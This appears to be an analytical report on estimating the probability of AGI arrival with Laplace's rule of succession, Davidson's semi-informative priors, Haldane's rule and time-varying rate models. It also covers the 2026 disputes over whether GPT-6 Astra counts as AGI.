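These forecasts are hard to believe together. Software that meets the strictest standard also meets the other two, so the strictest and loosest milestones can be equally likely only if there is no chance of reaching the loosest without the strictest. The rule gives both the same probability by the end of every future year, which implies that the cost of human-level software would fall a millionfold in the same calendar year that the software first appeared.

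Ignorance about AI doesn't justify this result, because even someone who knows nothing about the field can see that a cheap system of this kind is harder to build than an expensive one.

A similar problem arises when AGI is defined as a list of abilities. Davidson notes that many definitions take this form, such as automating driving, teaching and consulting, or reaching human level in vision, language and planning. The rule gives a 12.3% chance by 2036 whether it is applied to a single missing ability or to the whole list. If two abilities are missing and progress on each is independent, the chance of having both by the end of 2036 is (10/81)², or 1.5% (own arithmetic). Davidson accepts that treating AGI as a single event is accurate only if the listed abilities are highly correlated.

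His framework can put milestones in the right order because the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability for each one. If she chooses 1/100 for the expensive version of AGI and 1/300 for the affordable version, then after 70 failures their chances of arriving by the end of 2036 are 5.6% and 2.6% (own arithmetic).

Those numbers are hard to choose. Davidson lists as a weakness that his methods are insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI. He estimates the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with classes of project he describes in words such as "ambitious" and "serious". A slightly easier version of AGI would fit the same descriptions, so he would probably give it the same probability of 1/300.

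He thinks a reasonable person could differ from his estimates by a factor of three or more in either direction, and that only the first significant figure of his results is meaningful. The effect of a small change in the definition is well within that margin. The effect of a thousandfold change in the permitted cost may be outside it, and in that case a forecaster has to judge the difficulty of each version separately.

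### Splitting AGI into separate events

The rule also gives inconsistent probabilities when a forecaster divides one event into several. For example, the first AGI could be built in the United States or elsewhere. Neither has happened in 70 years, so the rule gives each a chance of 1/72 for 2027. The first AGI must be built in one place or the other, so the total chance of AGI that year should be the sum of the two, 1/36. But applying the rule directly to AGI gives 1/72.

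More divisions make the total larger. If the forecaster splits the world into nine regions and gives each a 12.3% chance of building the first AGI by the end of 2036, the chances add up to 111% (own arithmetic).

The total grows because the forecaster adds a new virtual success each time she applies the rule. She can prevent this by splitting one virtual success between the parts. If the United States and the rest of the world get half each, each has a chance of 1/144, and the total is 1/72 again (own arithmetic). She could also split it unequally, based on what she knows about where the research takes place.

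This repair works only once the forecaster has decided which event gets one whole virtual success. AGI seems a more natural choice than AGI from a particular country, but it is also just one case of broader events, such as the arrival of any technology that transforms work. If the broader event gets the virtual success, AGI gets only a fraction of it. The rule doesn't determine which event to choose.

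### Forecasting many technologies at once

Davidson imagines applying his framework to every transformative technology that scientists are trying to build, and supposes that there were ten in 2020. The expected number that arrive in a decade is the sum of each technology's chance of arriving in that decade, even if the technologies depend on one another. If this sum is implausibly large, at least some of the chances must be too high.

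Davidson puts the expected number of such technologies arriving in ten years below 0.5, and takes this as a reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/100. Lowering the limit to 0.25 brings the probability below 1/300.

Laplace's rule exceeds both limits. If all ten technologies have each had 70 failed years, it predicts 1.2 arrivals by the end of 2036. A first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 0.56, and 1/300 gives 0.26 (own arithmetic).

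One reply is that the ten technologies aren't alike. Davidson gives the example of alchemy, the attempt to turn lead into gold. A forecaster would start counting failed years long before 1956, might start with a much higher probability that the goal is impossible, and would expect hardly anyone to work on it in the coming decades. Each of these lowers the forecast, so a sensible use of the framework would give alchemy a lower chance than AGI.

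He considers the comparison with other technologies highly relevant in principle, but puts very little weight on his exact limits because he finds the objection hard to apply cleanly. The result depends on how many technologies belong on the list and how many transformative inventions a decade normally brings. The comparison is still a useful check on Laplace's rule, which predicts more than one transformative invention per decade when applied to a list of technologies that nobody has yet invented.

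### Whether 2026 was a failed year

Almost everyone would agree that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2022. Whether it arrived between 2023 and 2026 depends on the definition of AGI.

Early in 2026, an essay in *Nature* argued that AGI was already here. If so, the success probably came in 2025 or earlier. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims depend on changing the term's meaning. The term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Later definitions equated it with high scores on standard tests or the ability to do a large share of economically useful work.

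In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, when an AI might be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought this was already possible and said AGI had been achieved, although he pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep its value. Fortune (2026) noted that few AI researchers accept this definition, which is much narrower than most.

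The argument became more heated when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back on "about this time", and perhaps on this model, as the moment AGI was created. Three days later, Huang announced that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Brockman's written response that the AGI era had begun "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

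The best evidence for these claims was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

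ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It regarded Astra as meaningful progress, but its president, Greg Kamradt, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". He had said when the test was introduced that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Live Science reports that the organisers' reason is that the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules and lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

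The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar point on the day of the launch in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the result impressive but expected the system to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. When Huang made his announcement, Marcus objected that it offered neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia made the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra.

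At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten very different tasks. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the two men would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. Business Today reports that Marcus thought Astra succeeded at only one or two. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence and that critics are moving the goalposts.

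OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. On 28 October, EconoTimes (2026) still considered it an open question whether Astra met this standard. OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of workplace tasks. Live Science reports that Astra ranked lower than its predecessor on a version of GDPval run by the firm Artificial Analysis, which covers 44 occupations.

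The table shows how the same year can be a success or a failure.

| Standard for AGI | Was 2026 a failed year? |
|---|---|
| AI could start a company that reaches a value of $1 billion | No, according to Huang |
| AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Disputed |
| AI can learn any human skill as efficiently as a human | Probably; ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI |
| AI succeeds at eight of ten tasks set in 2024 | Yes, according to Marcus |
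| AI does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | Probably |

The last row is Davidson's definition, and the judgement on it is this report's own. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on a test of multi-step business tasks and 57.9% on a test of system administration and software engineering. Neither figure comes with a human score for comparison, but the results make it unlikely that Astra can do virtually everything a human can.

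Davidson's definition is more generous in one respect, because it lets several programs qualify together. AGI Society points out that a different, more capable OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, so the solution doesn't show what Astra can do. This is a fair objection to the claim that Astra is AGI, but under Davidson's definition the abilities of both models count.

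People who make detailed forecasts also distinguish between weaker and stronger versions of AGI. In late July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus showed expected dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900. Laplace's rule can't separate the two milestones and gives both a median date of 2097.

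### What the rule can say if AGI may already exist

Davidson's isolated forecaster learns once a year whether AGI exists. In 2026 that is disputed, so whoever tells her must first settle the question by examining what AI systems can do. It was easy to leave out this evidence while everyone agreed that AGI did not exist, but now the number of failed years depends on it.

A forecaster can apply the rule without taking a side by treating the four disputed years, 2023 to 2026, as unknown. That leaves 66 agreed failures, the last in 2022. The rule then gives a 4/71 chance (5.6%) that AGI arrived in the disputed years and a 14/81 chance (17.3%) that it arrives by the end of 2036. Counting the four years as failures lowers the second figure to 12.3% (own arithmetic).

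The 5.6% is only a starting point. It would be the same if nobody had released a new AI system since 2022, and anyone who knows about Astra has much better evidence to go on. She should choose a definition and decide how likely it is that existing systems already meet it. If she calls this probability q, then

chance that AGI exists by the end of 2036 = q + (1 − q) × 10/81.

The table shows how quickly q comes to dominate the result (own arithmetic).

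| Probability that AGI already exists (q) | Chance that it exists by the end of 2027 | Chance that it exists by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 13.2% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 21.1% |
| 50% | 50.7% | 56.2% |

A 1% chance that AGI already exists adds almost as much to a forecast for 2027 as the rule does. If a forecaster is certain that AGI exists, the rule has nothing left to forecast. Laplace's formula gives 2/72 for the next year after one success and 69 failures, but this can't be the probability of AGI's first arrival, which would already have happened.

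Davidson thought the state of AI research might allow people in 2021 to rule out AGI for the next five years. He suggested accounting for this by counting those years as failures in advance, which reduced his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

Success under a loose definition should also affect forecasts for a strict one. Suppose one person thinks AI came close to Davidson's standard in 2026, while another thinks it is still nowhere near. Both count 70 failures, so the rule gives both a 1/72 chance of AGI in 2027. In Davidson's view, ignoring the distance to AGI made near-term forecasts too high in 2021, but after the results of 2026 it could make them too low.

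The definition also has to stay the same throughout the count. If people make it stricter whenever a system is about to meet it, every year will be a failure, however much AI improves. Repeatedly loosening it will eventually produce a success even if AI hardly improves. Marcus and his co-authors accuse those who announce AGI of loosening the definition, and Forrester accuses Marcus of making it stricter. After either change, the count would reflect what people meant by AGI in different years, and a forecaster could learn little from it about how hard AGI is to build. Marcus and Brundage reduced this risk by writing down their ten tasks nearly two years before anyone could test Astra on them.

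## Even odds in the first year, and the chance that AGI never comes

Once a forecaster has defined AGI and counted 70 failures, the main choice left is the prior. Davidson's central objection to Laplace's rule is that it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and a 91% chance within the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly, and people in 1956 already knew that. The rule also wrongly treats AGI's eventual arrival as certain. A forecaster who corrects only this second fault, by starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible, ends up with a chance below 1% for the next ten years.

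### How the first guess carries into today's forecast

The 70 failures so far have greatly reduced the early optimism, but Davidson argues that some must remain, because a forecaster who started with a lower chance and saw the same failures would now have a lower estimate. Under Laplace's rule, the failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. Davidson wants the forecast to also reflect that projects of this kind usually take a long time.

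His remedy lowers the first-trial probability from 1/2 to 1/X. With one virtual success and n failures,

chance of success on the next trial = 1/(X + n).

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives the forecast for a longer period:

chance of success in the next t years = t/(X + n + t − 1).

The table applies both formulas to 70 failures. Its last column shows how likely each prior made those failures in 1956 (own arithmetic).

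| First-trial probability | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Median date | Initial chance of 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12.3% | 2097 | 1.4% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 7.8% | 2145 | 41% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% | 2195 | 59% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% | 2395 | 81% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 0.9% | 3095 | 93% |

In 1956, the yearly chance of AGI under Laplace's rule was 150 times the chance given by a forecaster with X = 300. The ratio is now about five and would not fall to two until 2252 (own arithmetic).

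The damage to Laplace's forecast depends on how X compares with the 70 failures. Someone who thinks AGI had even odds of arriving within a decade of Dartmouth would choose X = 11. This lowers the first-year chance from 50% to 9%, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 11.1% (own arithmetic), only about one percentage point below Laplace's figure. Observing that 50% was too high is therefore not enough to support Davidson's objection. There must also be a reason to think that a sensible person in 1956 would have expected AGI to take many decades or centuries.

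### How Davidson chose the first-trial probability

Davidson looked for that reason in four groups of comparable cases. The group he considered most informative was technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, his conservative estimate gives such a project a 25% chance of succeeding within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance within 50 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/50.

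The other groups were rougher guides. Inventions that transformed work and society are so rare that he put the probability below 1/130. Data collected by AI Impacts, a research group, suggested that an unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1-in-170 chance of being settled in the next year, although he doubted that proving a theorem resembles building AGI. A comparison with other technologies now under development suggested upper limits of 1/100 or 1/300.

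Davidson calls all these arguments "fairly weak" and combines them by judgement. He prefers values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and would choose about 1/300 if he had to name one. His reviewers suggested other comparisons, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation. A forecaster who weighted the ancient ambitions heavily would presumably choose a far lower probability.

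With X = 300, the 70 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. The 2.6% forecast therefore comes mostly from Davidson's judgement about research projects, and very little from the record of AI. He concludes that, within his framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mainly on the belief that AGI looked centuries away before the research began.

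### Replies from Sempere and Rice

In *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson (2021) presented his findings on the Effective Altruism Forum and invited comments. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, replied that he was still tempted to use Laplace's rule.

Sempere pointed out that the founders of the field were very optimistic. The Dartmouth proposal asked for ten people and two months, and predicted "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Davidson doubted that the participants would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year, and thought they would have been wrong if they had. But he accepted their optimism as a reason to raise the first-trial probability somewhat.

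Davidson is right about this, because progress on one problem is a much smaller achievement than AGI, and people proposing a project have an incentive to sound hopeful. But the proposal weakens the case for values as low as 1/1,000, because it shows that some well-informed people did not expect the work to take centuries.

Sempere also asked whether Laplace's figure was too high. He calculated that if AGI before 2028 is ruled out, the rule gives a 10.4% chance by 2036, close to Davidson's central estimate of 8%. His formula keeps the yearly chance fixed at 1/73 for eight years. Letting it fall with each year without AGI, as the rule requires, gives 8/81, or 9.9% (own arithmetic).

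The correction is small. A larger problem is that Sempere compared an eight-year forecast from Laplace's rule with Davidson's sixteen-year one. Davidson replied that his 8% estimate assumed only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, and that assuming the same through the end of 2028 would reduce it to about 4%. Over the same eight years, Laplace's rule gives more than twice that figure.

The gap is even wider if both forecasters count only calendar years. With X = 300, the chance of AGI in those eight years is 8/379, or 2.1% (own arithmetic). Davidson's 4% is higher because it also includes the rapid growth in AI researchers and computing power. The top of his range, about 9%, is close to Laplace's result, but he said such a high value would be unreasonable without forecasts of that growth.

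Sempere's best argument was that Davidson might be counting the same evidence twice. We call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because decades of work have not produced it, so a forecaster who lowers the first-trial probability because AGI is highly ambitious, and then updates on those decades of failure, counts the failures twice.

Davidson answered that the description would have been appropriate in 1956, because AGI would automate nearly all labour. He also had trouble finding comparable cases that supported a value above 1/50. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have made his preferred range too pessimistic.

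Suppose a forecaster's 1/300 already reflects all 70 failures, making it her estimate for 2027. If she updates on them again, she counts them twice and gets a ten-year chance of 2.6% instead of the correct 10/309, or 3.2%. The same mistake matters much more with 1/100, where it gives 5.6% instead of 9.2% (own arithmetic). Double counting could therefore explain much of the gap between Laplace's 12.3% and the upper end of Davidson's range, but little of the gap between 12.3% and his central value.

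Issa Rice's building analogy in Issawiki does not justify the even odds either. Laplace's rule would give a new building a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year, which is reasonable only for someone who has never seen another building. A forecaster who sets aside what she knows about other research projects is in a similar position, but she would need to take that knowledge into account before acting on the forecast.

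### Testing the prior against the record

The dispute so far has been about what a reasonable person would have believed in 1956. The 70 years since then offer some evidence, because under Laplace's rule the chance of 70 failures in a row was only 1/71.

A low probability does not by itself refute a prior, because any prior that spreads belief over many possible histories makes most of them unlikely. Laplace's rule also gave a chance of only 1/110 to AGI first arriving in 1966 (own arithmetic), and if that had happened, nobody would have abandoned the rule for being too optimistic. The case against Laplace's rule is that a rival prior, stated without knowledge of the outcome, made the actual history much more likely.

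With X = 300, the same 70 failures had an 81% chance of happening, about 58 times their chance under Laplace's rule. A forecaster who gave the two priors equal weight in 1956 should now give Laplace's less than 2%. If she started with 90% on Laplace's, she should now give it 14%, and the mixture would give a chance of about 4% that AGI arrives by the end of 2036. She would still consider Laplace's prior more likely only if she had started with more than 98% on it (own arithmetic).

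Davidson used this argument in his reply to Sempere, saying that a forecaster who began with several priors would now put extremely little weight on Laplace's. That is true unless she started out nearly certain of Laplace's prior. The argument also gives her a reason to reject the uniform prior without relying on Davidson's four groups of comparable cases.

The test cannot determine which lower value she should choose. It always favours the more pessimistic prior, because the record contains only failures. A first-trial probability of one in a million would make 70 failures almost certain, but that is no reason to adopt it. The differences are small among the values Davidson considers plausible. The 70 failures are only about 1.6 times as likely under X = 1,000 as under X = 100 (own arithmetic).

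Davidson gave an example with equal initial weights on 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. By the end of 2020, the failures had reduced the weight on 1/10 to 7.4% and raised the weights on 1/100 to 36% and 1/1,000 to 56%. Updating the weights lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. At the end of 2026, the same mixture gives a 3.3% chance for the next ten years, compared with 5.9% with fixed weights (own arithmetic).

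Sempere cautioned that if someone had built AGI early and it had been highly dangerous, there might be nobody left to observe the success. Survivors could then see a long run of failures however easy AGI was to build. The failures would therefore not count as evidence against Laplace's rule, but they could not lower its estimate either. A forecaster who fully accepted this argument would be left with even odds of AGI in 2027, so the argument does not support 1/72.

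### Putting some probability on "never"

Laplace's rule assigns zero probability to AGI never arriving, because the chance of continued failure shrinks towards zero as the forecast period grows. The same is true of Davidson's lower first-trial probabilities. To allow for AGI being impossible, a forecaster has to assign some probability to the yearly chance being exactly zero.

Let w be the probability she initially gives to "never", and L the chance that her other prior gave to the observed failures. "Never" predicted every failure with certainty and so keeps its full weight, while the other prior keeps only a fraction L. After the update,

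probability of "never" = w/(w + (1 − w)L).

With w = 20% and Laplace's rule, L is 1/71 and the probability of "never" is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/71), or about 95%. Multiplying the remaining 5% by 12.3% gives a 0.7% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. With X = 100, L is 99/169, the probability of "never" rises only to 30%, and the ten-year chance is 3.9% (own arithmetic).

The forecaster who gave AGI the lower probability in the first year now gives it almost six times the other's probability in the next ten. Davidson gave the same example to Sempere, counting failures to the end of 2020. Under Laplace's rule, he put the probability that AGI never comes at 92% and the probability that it comes by 2036 at 1.6%. With X = 100, he put them at 29% and 6.3%.

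His figures for X = 100 are correct, but those for Laplace's rule do not match yearly trials. After 64 failures, the chance that AGI never comes is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/65), or 94%, and the chance that it arrives by 2036 is 1.1%. A result of 92% would require about 45 failures (own arithmetic). The correction slightly strengthens his point.

The next table shows how the starting weight on "never" affects the forecast. Each cell gives the current probability of "never", followed by the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 (own arithmetic).

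| Initial probability of "never" | Laplace's rule | X = 100 | X = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0; 12.3% | 0; 5.6% | 0; 2.6% |
| 1% | 42%; 7.2% | 1.7%; 5.5% | 1.2%; 2.6% |
| 10% | 89%; 1.4% | 16%; 4.7% | 12%; 2.3% |
| 20% | 95%; 0.7% | 30%; 3.9% | 24%; 2.0% |
| 50% | 99%; 0.2% | 63%; 2.1% | 55%; 1.2% |

Under Laplace's rule, even a 1% initial probability that AGI is impossible grows to 42% and cuts the ten-year chance of AGI by over 40%. The 12.3% figure therefore depends on near certainty in 1956 that AGI was possible, which is a strange requirement for a prior that is supposed to express ignorance.

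The jump to 95% comes mostly from the uniform prior rather than from evidence that AGI is impossible. That prior gives only a 1% probability to yearly chances below 1 in 100. Once past failures have ruled out the high values, the possibility that AGI is achievable but very hard has little weight, so "never" gets almost all the probability. With X = 100, that possibility starts with much more weight and explains the failures nearly as well as "never" does.

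Davidson considers such large shifts towards impossibility implausible, and takes them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. With a 20% initial weight on "never", the ten-year chance peaks at about 5% when X is around 35, and falls if the forecaster is more or less optimistic about the first year (own arithmetic).

Davidson gives "never" an initial weight of 10% in his central and high estimates and 20% in his low one. Part of this weight covers the possibility that AGI requires so many separate advances that a century of effort has a negligible chance of producing it. Such a project is practically impossible over the next ten years but could succeed over thousands of years, so the weight suits a forecast to 2036 better than a very long one.

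### Haldane's rule of succession

Assigning a nonzero probability to "never" is a version of a method that J. B. S. Haldane published in 1932. His rule of succession differs from the Haldane prior, which has no virtual observations and makes "never" certain after a single failure. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Sandy Zabell and Quentin Gronau explain that the rule was meant to solve an old problem with general laws.

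Their example is the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It has no known exception up to 4 × 10^18, yet Laplace's rule gives zero probability that it is always true. De Morgan noticed the difficulty in 1847. After 100 confirming cases, Laplace's rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 cases all agreeing, a result he called "at variance with all our notions".

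Haldane's solution was to give the general law its own share of the prior. In the simplest version, the law has a probability of 1/2, and the remaining 1/2 is spread according to Laplace's uniform prior. After n confirming cases, the law's probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is the probability that every future case will agree, whereas Laplace's rule gives the same number for the next case alone.

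For AGI, the "law" is that every year will be a failure. After 70 failures, the law has a probability of 71/72. AGI can arrive in 2027 only if the law is false, which has a probability of 1/72, and in that case Laplace's rule gives AGI a 1/72 chance of arriving that year. The overall chance for 2027 is therefore 1/72 × 1/72 = 1/5,184, or 0.02%. By 2097, when Laplace's rule reaches even odds, the total chance of AGI under Haldane's is only 0.7% (own arithmetic).

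The chance of an exception therefore shrinks roughly as 1/n² instead of 1/n, which Haldane thought a more reasonable measure of confidence in a well-tested law. For a general initial probability w on the law, Wagenmakers and colleagues give the chance of an exception on the next trial as

(1 − w)/((n + 2)(nw + 1)).

Haldane's printed formula had 1 in place of 1 − w, probably because of a typographical error. When w = 1, the printed version wrongly allows an exception to a law that is certain. With w = 20% and 70 failures, the correct formula gives a 1-in-1,350 chance that AGI arrives in 2027, while the printed one gives 1 in 1,080 (own arithmetic).

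Wagenmakers and colleagues also replace the uniform prior with a family of priors that treat exceptions as rarer from the start. Applied to AGI, this is Davidson's family, with α = X − 1. They calculate that n confirming cases multiply the odds on the law by n/α + 1. After 70 failures, the odds on "never" have therefore grown 71-fold under Laplace's rule, but only 1.7-fold with X = 100 and 1.2-fold with X = 300 (own arithmetic). This is why the lump of prior probability on "never" hardly matters for a forecaster who already thought AGI was hard.

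Haldane's even odds on the law are easier to accept for the Goldbach conjecture than for AGI. A mathematical fact could rule out every exception to the conjecture at once, but AGI could fail to arrive for 70 years just because it is difficult to build. Davidson notes that experts regard AGI as feasible in principle, and we know from human brains that a physical system can do the cognitive work. Some weight on "never" is still reasonable, because his definition also requires AGI to cost no more than a human, and we can't infer from brains that a computer can meet that requirement. Giving "never" a prior probability of 10% lowers the ten-year chance of AGI from 2.6% to 2.3% if X is 300, and from 12.3% to 1.4% under Laplace's rule.

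## The assumption of a constant chance per year

Laplace's rule, Davidson's variants of it and Haldane's rule all assume that AGI was as likely to arrive in 1957 as in 2026, if it was possible at all. The forecast probability for the next year falls as years pass without AGI, but the underlying chance p stays the same. A constant chance is hard to believe in a field whose researchers build on earlier work and use far better computers than their predecessors did.

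If the yearly chance of AGI has risen in proportion to the time since 1956, rather than staying constant, the ten-year forecast nearly doubles, from 12.5% to 23.4%. But for a forecaster who expected AGI to take centuries, assuming a rising chance lowers the ten-year forecast.

### Edison's filaments

A constant chance per year implies that a failed year brings researchers no closer to AGI. Some critics consider the model useless for this reason, whatever unit the forecaster counts in. They argue that the first attempts at any particular invention have almost no chance of success, and that the chance rises as the prerequisites are met, until success is nearly inevitable.

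Defenders of the model reply that a lot of invention is trial and error. Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials for his light bulb filament before carbonised cotton thread worked. Each failure did little to improve the odds for the next material, and he would have succeeded sooner if he had tried the thread sooner. The model's defenders add that many different designs might achieve AGI, so researchers may find one by luck.

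But Edison's search was only the last part of a much longer effort. Humphry Davy had made a wire glow with electricity in the early 1800s, and inventors were patenting incandescent lamps about forty years before Edison patented his. No one in ancient Greece could have made an incandescent lamp, however many materials they tried. A constant chance per year describes a few years in Edison's laboratory fairly well, but not the whole history of electric lighting. Seventy years of AI research look more like that whole history, so the critics are probably right that p isn't constant.

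### What matters is the total wait

Davidson accepts that AI research is not literally a series of independent trials with a fixed chance of success. He defends the model by arguing that a forecast depends only on the distribution of the total time from the start date to AGI. The trials are one way to produce such a distribution, and he argues that his family of distributions is flexible enough to approximate others he might reasonably have used. He therefore thinks that his results depend mainly on his choice of inputs, and that a different framework would not change them much.

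Part of this defence is correct, because very different processes can produce the same distribution. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that AGI takes more than n years is 1/(n + 1). A forecaster would get the same figure if she knew that the chance of success was exactly 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, with nothing left to learn about p. She would also get it if the arrival date were already fixed and she spread her belief over the possible dates in the same way.

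Similarly, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) writes in *The Lindy Effect* that the Pareto distribution can come from a risk that really declines, from uncertainty about a constant risk, or from uncertainty about a lifespan that is already fixed. Someone who sees only how long a thing has lasted can't tell these apart.

However, the defence does not show that the distribution has the right shape. In every version of Davidson's model, whatever the first-trial probability and number of virtual successes, the chance of success in the next year starts at its highest and falls with each failure. Critics can still object, without mentioning trials, that the model gives the highest chance to the early years, which should have had the lowest.

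How much this matters depends on how far the chance falls. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it drops only to 1/370 after 70 failures, so it is nearly constant over that period. Under Laplace's rule, it drops from 1/2 to 1/72, which is almost the reverse of what the critics describe.

### Research in stages

Davidson also tested models in which researchers must reach several goals to build AGI, in some cases in a fixed order. These models lower the chance of AGI in the first few decades, because researchers can't reach the last goal before the earlier ones. But their results for 2036 are similar to those of his simple model. He attributes this to the models making no assumption about how many goals researchers had already reached by 2020.

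A two-stage model shows how this happens. Suppose each stage has its own constant but unknown rate of success, and even odds of being finished within 50 years of its start. The chance that a stage is still unfinished after u years of work is then 50/(50 + u). The difficulties of the two stages are independent, and the forecaster learns only whether AGI exists.

The table compares this model with one in which the first success is already AGI (own arithmetic).

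| Years without AGI so far | Chance in the next ten years, one stage | Chance in the next ten years, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 9.1% | 5.1% |
| 70 | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 3.8% | 3.4% |

With two stages, the chance per year starts near zero, peaks after about 55 years and then slowly declines. It rises as researchers become more likely to have finished the first stage, then declines because a long wait suggests that at least one stage is very hard. The two models differ by a factor of ten in the first decade, but only by a factor of about 1.5 after 70 years.

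Splitting AGI into stages therefore removes the early optimism without changing the present forecast much. The same is true of Laplace's rule. Applying it to each of two stages in turn gives a chance of just under 13% that AGI arrives by the end of 2036, compared with 12.3% for a single stage (own arithmetic).

The agreement depends on the forecaster not knowing which stage research has reached. In the model with 50-year stages, the chance that researchers have finished the first stage by the end of 2026 is 44%. Her ten-year forecast would rise from 5.0% to 10.5% if she learned that they had, and fall to 0.7% if she learned that they had not (own arithmetic). A sequential model can thus justify using the simple rule when the forecaster doesn't know how far research has progressed, but even a rough idea of progress could change the forecast substantially.

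### A chance that rises with time

In the two-stage model, the rate of arrival rises because of hidden progress, but a forecaster can also assume a rising rate directly. For example, the rate u years after 1956 could be c × u, where c is an unknown constant. The rate in 2026 would then be seven times the rate in 1966, whatever the value of c.

Adding up the rate over the first T years gives the area of a triangle with base T and height cT, which is cT²/2. If c were known, the chance of no arrival in those years would be

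e^(−cT²/2).

Since c is unknown, she gives it a flat prior from zero to infinity, as the time-invariant rule does for a constant rate. After T years without AGI, the weight on each value of c is multiplied by the expression above. Integrating over all values of c gives a total remaining weight of 2/T².

After another t years without AGI, the total would be 2/(T + t)². Dividing the second total by the first gives

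chance of no arrival in the next t years = (T/(T + t))².

This makes the chance of no AGI the square of its value under the time-invariant rule. With T = 70, the chance of no AGI in 2027 is (70/71)², or 97.2%, which leaves a 2.8% chance, or about 1/36, that it arrives that year. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 is (70/80)², or 76.6%, which leaves a 23.4% chance that it arrives by then. The median arrival date is 2055, compared with 2096 under the time-invariant rule (own arithmetic).

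The forecast is higher mainly because the past failures count for less. When the rate rises steadily from zero, 70 years of research contain as many expected successes as 35 years at the 2026 rate. Counting 35 failed years and then holding the rate constant gives 10/45, or 22.2%. The rise in the rate between 2026 and 2036 adds only about one percentage point (own arithmetic).

A steeper rise gives the early years even less weight. The table uses a flat prior on the scale in every row and compounds the percentage growth continuously (own arithmetic).

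| How the rate changes | Rate in 2026 compared with 1966 | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same | 1.4% | 12.5% | 70 years |
| In proportion to time | 7 times | 2.8% | 23.4% | 29 years |
| In proportion to time squared | 49 times | 4.2% | 33.0% | 18 years |
| Grows 4% a year | 11 times | 4.2% | 34.4% | 17 years |
| Grows 10% a year | about 400 times | 9.5% | 63.2% | 7 years |

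She can't work out which row is right from seventy failures, because each row has a free scale, and a low enough scale makes the failures unsurprising under any of them. She has to choose the shape based on what she knows about research, and that choice can move the forecast from 12.5% to 63.2%.

Growth at a steady percentage is a plausible assumption, since the price of computing has fallen at a roughly steady percentage rate. But if the chance of AGI had risen in step with the amount of computing a dollar buys, about tenfold every six years, the same method would give a 32% chance of AGI in 2027 and 98% by the end of 2036 (own arithmetic). When Davidson counts computing power or researchers' work, he avoids such figures by treating each percentage increase as one trial. If the input grows at a steady percentage rate, every year then contains the same number of trials, and the chance per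 year is constant again. A constant yearly chance is therefore more reasonable than it first appears for someone who thinks that progress depends on doublings of effort.

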